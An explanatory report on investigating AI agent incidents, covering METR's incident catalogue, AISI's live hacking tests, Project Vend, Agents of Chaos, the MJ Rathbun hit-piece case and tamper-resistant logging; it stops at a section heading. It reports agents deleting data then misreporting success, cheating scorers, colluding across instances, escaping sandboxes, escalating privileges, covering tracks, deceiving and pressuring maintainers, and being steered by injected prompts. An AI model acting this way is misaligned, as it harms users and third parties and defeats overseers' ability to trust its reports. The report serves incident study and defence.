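# Investigating AI agents in real deployments: records, reconstruction and evidence

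## What it means to investigate an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take an action, see the result and act again. Companies use agents to write and run software, sort files, browse websites and handle accounts. Some agents have caused harm that nobody asked for while doing this work, and a small field of research has developed to find out what happened in these cases and why.

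On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". One witness was Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Painter (2026) told the senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Such information is hard to get, even when the agent worked on an ordinary office server and left a full log.

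### An agent deletes the wrong files

Suppose a small firm's shared server is almost full, and an employee tells an agent to free up space without touching anything people still need.

The model can only read and write text. The software around it, called the scaffold, does everything else. It gives the model the employee's instruction and a list of tools, runs whatever the model requests, and manages the model's memory when the job gets long. The model starts by writing a few lines of reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. In them it plans to find the largest folders and then look for temporary files. It then writes a tool call, which is a request for a single action, in this case running a command that lists folders by size. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes more reasoning and another call. On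 the sixth call, the agent deletes a 40-gigabyte folder named "exports_old", which held the only copy of four years of invoices. On the seventh, it checks the free space. It then reports to the employee that it has removed temporary files and that nothing important is gone.

The transcript is the record of the run, from the instruction through the reasoning and tool calls to the last result. The invoices would have survived if the firm had given the agent a copy of the files in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. But the agent ran on the live server because the full disk was there.

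The transcript shows that the agent issued the delete command, but it gives much less evidence of why. Perhaps the model took "old" to mean "disposable". Perhaps the listing showed that a colleague had opened the folder the day before, but the scaffold cut that line to save memory, so the model never received it. The chain of thought might contain a remark that the folder was still in use, immediately followed by the delete command, which would be a much worse finding. Or an outsider might have planted an instruction in a file that the agent opened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a real exploit of this kind, in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, put malicious instructions into an email and got the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

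So at least four different faults could produce the same command, and they need different repairs. For example, retraining the model does not fix a scaffold that drops lines.

The same paper defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The lost invoices qualify. Other investigators also count events in which an agent exceeded its authority but no harm followed. This wider definition is more useful here, because an agent that deletes a folder against instructions has behaved the same way whether or not the server has a backup.

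### How an investigation differs from a test

In an evaluation, researchers choose the task, build the environment and decide what counts as a failure before the agent runs, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. For the deleted folder, they might build two hundred fake servers, put a folder with a misleading name on each, and count how many the agent deletes. An investigation instead starts from conduct that has already occurred.

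Experience so far suggests that better evaluations will not make investigations unnecessary. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that evaluations of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system) demonstrate behaviours that may not occur in real settings. Tests also miss behaviours that do occur. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Some failures depend on details that evaluators would not think to reproduce, such as misleading folder names across two hundred servers, until an incident like the loss of invoices reveals them.

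An investigator has little of the control that an evaluation provides. Nobody designed the situation on the office server. It combined dozens of features, including the folder's name, the vague instruction and the pressure of a full disk, and there was no comparison case without one of them. The standard of conduct is also open to dispute. A test designer writes down what the agent may touch, but the employee wrote "anything people still need", and an investigator has to work out what that phrase permitted.

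Investigators usually have only partial records. Evaluators can turn on any logging they want before a test, but investigators depend on what the firm kept, which may include the tool calls but not the chain of thought. If the agent accessed another company's systems, some of the evidence belongs to that company.

Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the event. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same starting point can lead to different runs. By the time anyone looks, the server has changed, and perhaps the model has too. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of fifty, ten independent reruns will all miss it about 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), so ten reruns without the behaviour are very weak evidence that it did not occur in the original run.

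Deployed agents also affect real people. The firm wants its invoices back today, but restoring the disk may overwrite traces that an investigator needs. The transcript may contain many customers' names. The company that built the agent has a commercial interest in the investigation's findings. Aviation and healthcare have long dealt with similar problems, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that the AI field learn from their formal reporting systems, which collect data on near-misses as well as accidents.

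Whether work counts as an investigation or an evaluation doesn't depend on where the conduct occurred. Agents also misbehave during tests, in ways the testers never set out to measure. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's public catalogue of such cases, reports that METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating while evaluating what models can do. Asking why an agent cheated on a programming task is an investigation, even though the task was an evaluation. Incidents can also lead to new evaluations. After its incidents, Anthropic added new tests to its pre-release checks, including a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the contestant must find a hidden string. This version has no solution within the systems the agent may touch, and it tests whether the agent stays inside them anyway.

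### The questions

Investigators can try to answer five questions: what happened, which system did it, why, how often such things happen, and what caused them. Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Establishing what happened is easy for the office server, but harder for anyone outside the company that ran the agent. Transluce, a research organisation, publishes a series called *Incident Investigations* on agent activity it has found on the public internet. One post from October 2026 describes agents that tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs. The agents were built on models from several developers, including MiniMax, GLM and Grok. The investigators could establish that the agents made these attempts, but not that any had succeeded. A second post from the same day describes what may be an agent's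 task, a run of searches for historical newspapers across five archives, and lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

Most of the controversy is about why an agent did something, and in particular whether the model knowingly did harm against the user's wishes or made a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, introduces the term "model forensics" for the follow-up study that tries to tell the two apart, and argues that a bad action alone is not enough to do so. It also gives a reason for caution about reading malice into a transcript, which is that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour in the existing literature have mostly arrived at benign explanations.

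A behaviour's prevalence is how often it occurs, measured as a share of runs. Deleting a folder in one of every ten jobs would be a reason to switch the agent off, but deleting one in every ten million jobs might not be. Reconstructing a single case, however well, can't establish prevalence because it doesn't show how many runs there were in total.

An investigator can explain why an agent acted as it did in a particular run without knowing the underlying cause. For example, the investigator might establish that the model saw that a folder was in use and deleted it anyway to finish the job. The underlying cause might be a training process that rewarded finished jobs, or a manager who gave the agent deletion rights with no backup in place. Anthropic looked for a root cause of its incidents but could not identify a single one. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production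 models over time and hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that newer training environments were responsible.

METR has set out a more detailed list. METR's *Updates*, the index of its posts, gives 28 July 2026 as the date of *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the post divides the work into two areas. Under the scope and character of the misbehaviour, METR wants investigators to find out:

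- which models took part, under what conditions, and with what safeguards active
- how the agent's reasoning changed over the course of the incident
- whether the agent took active steps to deceive people
- whether separate instances of the model colluded
- whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances

The other area is root causes. This includes whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for some outputs over others), whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could get basic facts out sooner. It also wants outside researchers to have deep access to models and training data.

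The list is demanding, and its items are not all of the same kind. Somebody can look up which safeguards were active. But even a complete transcript of the incident can't show whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, because that is a question about runs that never took place. The list is also about the model, as the post's title suggests. The owner of the lost invoices would first ask questions that don't appear in The Decoder's account of the list, such as exactly what is gone and who else had copies.

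### METR's 44 incidents

For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they use them. The report mainly examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not the ability to hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company.

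Part of the evidence on motive comes from a catalogue of incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It has 44 entries so far, and METR grades each one on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on the level of oversight that would have caught or stopped the agent. The top tier is resistance to an active human investigation or attempted shutdown.

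The incidents came to METR by quite different routes:

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick, ad hoc review of cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | A search of public documents by an AI agent; METR kept every individual incident with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
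| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

METR left out evaluations designed to draw out misaligned behaviour, and believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. The Decoder lists sandbox escapes, fabricated results, attempts to cover tracks, and privilege escalation (gaining rights on a computer system that nobody granted). METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

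The 44 incidents don't give a rate. Nobody knows how many runs they came from, and METR picked 18 of them because they were interesting. The catalogue also can't be used to rank companies, because a developer that publishes nothing adds no cases to it. Thirteen incidents come from the system card of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that may reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish them as much as anything about the model.

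METR also reports that no agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44. This is weak evidence about incidents outside the catalogue, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in it. METR writes that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

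The weakest part is probably the word "knowingly". METR had very little information about many of the public cases, and whether an agent acted knowingly is what model forensics exists to find out. Less importantly, METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier, even though Opus 4.7 was the agent in seven of them.

The catalogue is much better as proof that these things happen and as a guide to where to look. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR found more broadly that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

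*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board over 7–13 July 2026 to work together on cheating the scorer of a hacking test. Each agent had its own sandbox for the test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

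## Ways of studying agents at work

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to start from the evidence it left behind, but researchers don't always have to wait for an incident. They can give an agent a real job and watch it, or invite people to provoke it. A company with many customers can look for patterns in its own usage data. When an agent belongs to a stranger, outsiders can try to reconstruct what it did from its public posts. Each approach answers some questions well and is nearly useless for others.

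### A real job: Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder, it could search the web, take notes, write to suppliers through a simulated email system, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. Andon Labs did the physical work.

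The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online. At the end of March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

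A field trial is good at finding failures like this one, which people would probably not think to test for, because the job keeps producing situations that nobody designed. It is much worse at explaining those failures. Anthropic had the messages and still reported that it did not know why the episode began or how the agent recovered. There was only one shop, and nobody could rerun that morning without the invented conversation to see whether the agent still mentioned the blazer.

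The later phases have a related problem, because several things changed at once. For phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model, gave the agent better tools and opened shops in two more cities. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The Decoder reports that weeks of negative margins largely ended, but the improvement could have come from the model, the tools or the new management. The result does show that this combination could run a shop without steadily losing money, though it still needed people to catch mistakes. At one point the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures.

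The office shop's customers were Anthropic employees, who know a great deal about language models. Many of them enjoyed tricking this one, so the office was probably a harsher test of gullibility than most shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna, with a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Its customers are members of the public, which makes the trial more realistic but also means that the agent's mistakes now affect people who don't work for the company running the experiment.

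### Inviting people to break the agents

Researchers can try to cause failures instead of waiting for them. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and asked twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat channels, memory files and scheduled tasks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and permission to run any command. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

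A researcher, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. She was not Ash's owner, the person who had set the agent up and controlled its permissions. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because the team had not finished setting it up. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and wiped its own email software. It reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

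The team could establish almost completely what happened, because they had everyone's messages and could compare the agent's report with the actual mailbox. The cause is more debatable. Shapira and colleagues attribute the outcome to a lack of common sense. That may be right, but the agent had few good options with no delete tool and a persistent human to deal with, and nobody gave it the tool and tried again.

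Another case comes closer to an explanation because it includes a comparison. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When the same person asked for the full email, Jarvis provided it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. Only the request had changed, which suggests that the refusal depended on how the request was worded and did little to protect the data.

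Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples and did not try to estimate failure rates. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Without failure rates, their eleven case studies don't support a comparison of Kimi with Claude. Conditions also varied, since the agents built on each model used separate chat servers, the researchers improvised their attacks, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through. Humans initiated most of what the agents did. Left to themselves, the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal and tended to ask for instructions. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of what they do alone.

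### 122 runs on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally gathered evidence about agents working alone. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. To see what the models could do at their best, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

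On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and searched the full set for similar conduct. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) gives the perspective of Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who warned the maintainer that the code was malware. The agent then argued with him in public through two accounts. Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion before he confirmed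 it by running the code in a sandbox.

Unlike Project Vend, this test has a total number of runs, so rates can be calculated. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3 percent). These rates are hard to generalize to other settings because AISI had chosen unusually permissive conditions. In a number of runs, it had also given the agents the wrong task prompt, which led them to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The wrong prompt doesn't explain every case, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the right instructions.

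The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed them. Ordinary statistical methods assume that runs are independent, and these were not. If one agent's misconduct made the next agent's more likely, ten runs with misconduct are weaker evidence of a general tendency than ten independent ones would be. Runs on the live internet can influence one another in this way even when each starts from a clean machine.

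### Counting across many deployments

Researchers need usage data to find out how common something is in ordinary use, and mostly only the companies that run the models have it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where researchers can follow a whole session. It also uses a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other firms build products on Claude. Claude models sorted the data, and the researchers saw the resulting categories and summaries rather than individual conversations, to protect customers' privacy.

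Half of Claude Code's stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with hundreds of sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That's plausible, although people who stay for hundreds of sessions may already have differed from the others when they started.

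Watching a single shop could not produce numbers like these, but they depend on what a model can recognise in a short piece of text. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of the API tool calls involved a human in some way and that 0.8 percent, about 8,000 calls in the sample, were irreversible actions such as sending an email to a customer. But Anthropic can't see whether anybody clicked "approve" inside another firm's software. It also can't join separate API requests into sessions, so it would miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. The model would probably have classified the deletion of the firm's invoices as routine tidying, because nothing in the command showed that the folder held the only copy.

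Usage data can give good rates for things that are easy to observe, such as how long an agent worked or whether it asked a question. Rates of misconduct are harder to measure because somebody has to decide what the agent was authorised to do. Searching stored runs for misconduct is a separate task with its own methods. Each developer also sees only its own models, so when an operator splits an agent's work across models from several developers, as in the next case, each developer sees only part of the work.

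### An agent seen only from outside

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, belonging to an agent known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, in response to an issue marked as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out public signs that this was an agent: clearly AI-generated code and a profile full of crustacean emoji, a running joke among OpenClaw users (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh's own post on The Shamblog, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

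At that point nobody outside knew who ran the agent, and at least three explanations were possible. The agent might have written and published the attack unprompted, its operator might have told it to, or a person might have written the post while posing as an agent.

Shambaugh went through the account's public activity and found that it had worked around the clock for 59 hours, with the attack appearing about eight hours in. This is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, but it barely helps determine whether the operator told the agent to attack or the agent did so on its own. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for things to do, so any agent left switched on can produce activity day and night. An instruction sent in a private chat would not have appeared on GitHub, so the public activity would look much the same whether or not the operator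 sent one.

Evidence from other agents was mixed. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on the same software and mostly waited for human instructions, which is a reason to suspect the operator. But their scheduled tasks often failed to run, and an agent with a different configuration could behave quite differently.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, they called the project a "social experiment", apologised to Shambaugh, and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh's follow-up, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, adds that the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

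The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right. Someone can make an attack like this more likely without asking for one, so asking whether the agent or the operator was behind it is less useful than it first seemed. The operator also may not have written the whole file. As Shapira and colleagues explain, an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instruction files, and the operator could not say where all of the lines had come from.

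The operator chose the general task and let the agent act on strangers' projects. The operator could have switched it off but did not for six days. The agent probably chose Shambaugh as a target and worded the post itself, and Shambaugh thinks this is the most likely account. But that account depends largely on the word of an anonymous person who had a reason to blame the software. The private messages between operator and agent on the day of the post would mostly settle who decided what. Each model provider had only part of the traffic, so the operator's own machine is the only place likely to hold a full set.

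Ash's case shows how much difference such messages make. Ash also ran on OpenClaw and took drastic action, but its public log shows that a human asked for the reset and confirmed it. Without that log, an outsider would have seen only an agent that destroyed its own email and then boasted about it online.

### Realism, control and repeatability

A study is realistic when the agent deals with real people and real consequences, controlled when the researchers decide what varies, and repeatable when they can start again from the same point. These qualities conflict mainly because researchers can't return real people and situations to their starting state. Shambaugh, for example, can't read the post about himself for the first time again, and the maintainer in the AISI case can't go back to being unsuspecting.

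Investigators usually regain control over the conditions by replacing the real environment with a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the agent just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet, so that they could change one piece of information at a time. However, the model may notice the simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of their analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If newer models keep getting better at this, investigators will learn less about real conduct from simulated repeats, at least until the simulations improve too.

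It makes sense, then, to use the designs in sequence. Field trials, live tests and public traces reveal conduct that nobody predicted, and simulations can test explanations for it. Usage data can sometimes show whether the conduct is common enough to worry about.

### People who never agreed to take part

Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran their shop, and the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* volunteered. But that experiment also had effects outside the laboratory. Ash wrote about the email incident on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and an outside agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. By contrast, the operator's "social experiment" used Shambaugh and other open-source maintainers as subjects without asking them.

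AISI could not have asked its subjects for consent beforehand, because nobody could have known who they would be. The agent picked its targets during a run, after it wrongly concluded from an email domain that a stranger's project was connected to the test. If an agent can choose whom to contact, the protection has to come from limits on what it can reach.

AISI reported no resulting real-world harm, which seems slightly generous. The malicious code did fail, but a student spent his time arguing with invented people and nearly decided he was wrong, and a maintainer received deceptive emails from a government body's test. AISI warned GitHub before publishing, helped remove what the agents had left behind, contacted the people affected, and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that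 most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of the runs. Restrictions like these make tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet, but that is a reasonable trade-off for experiments that could otherwise reach strangers.

The table sets the four designs against the five questions an investigation can ask.

| Design | What happened? | Which system did it? | Why? | How often? | What caused it? |
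|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial (Project Vend) | Yes, in detail | Yes | Seldom, because there is nothing to compare with | No | No, if several things change together |
| Live test (*Agents of Chaos*, AISI's 122 runs) | Yes, if researchers keep the messages and check the machines | Yes | Partly, where they vary the request | For that set-up only, and only if the runs don't affect each other | Gives candidates to test |
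| Usage data (Anthropic's autonomy study) | In outline | Only the developer's own models | No | Yes, for behaviour visible in the text | Correlations only |
| Public traces (MJ Rathbun) | Only what the agent did in public | Sometimes, though the operator's share often stays unclear | Hardly ever | No | Only if the operator cooperates |

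## What to record, and how to protect the records

An investigator can only use what somebody chose to record before the incident, usually without knowing what would go wrong. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan try to work out what to record by starting from the possible causes of an incident and listing the information an investigator would need to check each one.

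### Causes, and the information needed to find them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort causes into three classes. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from job to job, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to the particular job, such as a vague task, a tool that gives the agent more access than it needs, or a web page that contains hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly, or carried out a sound choice incorrectly. The term covers only observable flaws and doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person.

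The lost invoices could involve all of these. The folder's misleading name is a contextual factor, a scaffold that drops lines is a system factor, and reading "old" as "disposable" is an error of understanding. The firm can quickly rename its folders, but only whoever maintains the scaffold can stop it from dropping lines.

To tell such causes apart, investigators need activity logs, which contain everything that went into and came out of the model and each part of the scaffold. They also need documentation of the system and its change history, enough access to run it again, and details of the tools, including their state before and after the agent used them. According to the paper's table, the chain of thought and the agent's actions help identify every class of cause, while the user's prompt helps only with contextual factors.

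Much of this information is private, and the paper's central argument is that investigators need it anyway. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which are good enough to count incidents by sector but rarely to explain one. The paper gives the example of EchoLeak, an email exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories describe the attack, but they don't give outsiders enough information to tell whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. Without knowing that, they can't judge whether Microsoft's patch fixed the cause.

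*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes two levels of disclosure. An incident report would contain redacted logs, exact versions and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. This seems a sensible compromise, but without regulation it depends on companies voluntarily keeping and sharing evidence that may embarrass them.

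### The layers of a usable record

The conversation history is probably the easiest layer to get wrong. On a long job, the scaffold shortens the text it sends to the model by cutting old tool results or replacing them with a summary. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) warns that replaying the full transcript will not reproduce an action if the model never saw it. The firm needs to save the exact text of every request to the model, after any shortening. Otherwise nobody can tell why the agent acted, because the history is the same whether the model ignored a warning or never received it.

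Investigators also need the versions of the model and the scaffold, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A product name is not enough because the model can change while the name stays the same, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. Without versions, investigators can't tell which system acted or rerun the job on it. Documentation standards don't fill this gap yet. NIST, the US standards institute, has draft templates for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work (Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

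Records of tool calls need to include the full inputs and results, because without them an investigator can only partly reconstruct what happened. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, sets out minimum audit fields for agents. Zhao notes that these include the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. An investigator with only those fields would know that the agent sent an email, but not to whom.

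The record should include refused calls too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for programming, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent accepts only one call per turn. When the model sent several, SWE-agent refused the whole reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. Everything in the saved records was true, but a reader had no way to tell that calls were missing.

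Records of identities and permissions show whose authority the agent was using. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked a confirmation in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, through a separate server, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete and contains no such grant, so the email broke the policy. An investigator with only the agent's log would probably have concluded that a person had approved the email properly. Even the full set of logs can't show what the employee understood when clicking.

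The same invented firm cannot tell who sent one of its emails. The mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email passes through, shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the account. A separate account for each agent would remove most of this doubt.

A timestamp on each action lets investigators put events from different logs in order, which they need for any claim about causes. In Zhao's case the server logged the approval of another email at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered that email at 10:02:15. If the two machines' clocks disagreed by five seconds, the approval could appear to come after the email. It therefore helps to give each action an identifier that appears in every log.

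Snapshots of the file system record its contents before and after the agent acts. A delete command includes a folder's name but not its contents, so without a snapshot the firm may be unable to say what it lost, and no one can later run a fresh agent on the same files.

The last layer is the affected system's own logs, such as a mail provider's or a website's. Without them, investigators often can't tell whether an action succeeded. The agent Ash reported that an email was gone, and only checking the mailbox showed that it was still there. Another company may hold these logs without knowing that it has evidence to preserve.

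### One deletion, two logs

Suppose the firm with the lost invoices kept only a list of commands and the agent's final message. An investigator could see that the agent deleted "exports_old" and then gave the employee a false report, but couldn't tell which of the possible faults produced the command.

Now suppose the firm kept every layer. The tool result contains a line showing that a colleague opened the folder the day before. The saved text of the next request to the model lacks that line, so the model never received it. The version history shows that the scaffold's maintainers had lowered the length limit on tool results two days earlier. None of the text sent to the model contains a planted instruction, and in its chain of thought the model described the folder as an old export. The permission records show that the agent was using the employee's own account, which could delete anything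 on the server. A snapshot from that morning contains the invoices, and the server's log records a single deletion from the agent's session.

The investigator can now rule out that someone planted an instruction, or that the model saw a warning and ignored it. A mistake is the most likely explanation, and the scaffold and the broad permissions contributed to it. The investigator still doesn't know whether the model would have left the folder alone if it had received the missing line, but the firm can test this by restoring the snapshot, putting the line back and running the same version again.

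The cut line doesn't excuse the agent's final message. The agent told the employee that nothing important was gone, although it had never checked what the folder contained.

### Keeping the agent and its scaffold out of the log

An agent that can delete anything on a server can delete its own log. An agent told to free up space might well delete a large log file without trying to hide anything. The usual precaution is to send each entry to another machine as it is written, through an account that can add entries but not change or remove them. Some storage services can also block all deletions until a set date.

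This protects entries after they arrive, but it doesn't help if the software writing them leaves something out. The scaffold normally writes the transcript, and nothing else confirms it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework wrote and could add to.

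Zhao argues that a log the agent writes itself can never prove good conduct. Suppose an agent sent two approved emails in a month. In a second version of that month, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both versions, so any method that reads only this log must give the same answer for both and can't establish that every email was approved. Finding a violation is easier. One email in the gateway's log is enough if the agent sent it and a complete list of approvals has no matching entry.

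Dai and colleagues built a second record to deal with this. A scaffold has to call the model and act on the computer, so they placed loggers at both points, outside the scaffold's control. One logger saves every request to the model and every reply, and the other saves every process started and every file changed. A program then compares this second record with the scaffold's own. Anything missing from the scaffold's record is an omission, and anything that appears only there is a fabrication or a rewrite.

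They fixed the rules in advance for 84 runs, planted 66 alterations, and caught 64 of them. On the 84 untouched records, the check for fabrications flagged none and the check for omissions flagged 15, all because of real gaps in SWE-agent's records. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it is weaker evidence because they extended the exemptions after reading the records. With the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records, and this fell to one only after the extension.

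One experiment shows why the ledger needs both loggers. The researchers made a scaffold change failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the transcript, so the saved model traffic contained the same false results as the transcript. The logger on the computer had recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test failed. The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so it's unclear how well the method would work for an agent that runs for weeks across many websites.

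A ledger also has to be out of the operator's reach if the operator is under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people must still trust the operator who runs a log, even if the log only permits additions. The model provider's records can serve as an independent check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. But when a developer runs its own model, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack, the provider's records are no longer independent, so the victim's logs matter much more.

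### Hash chains and custody

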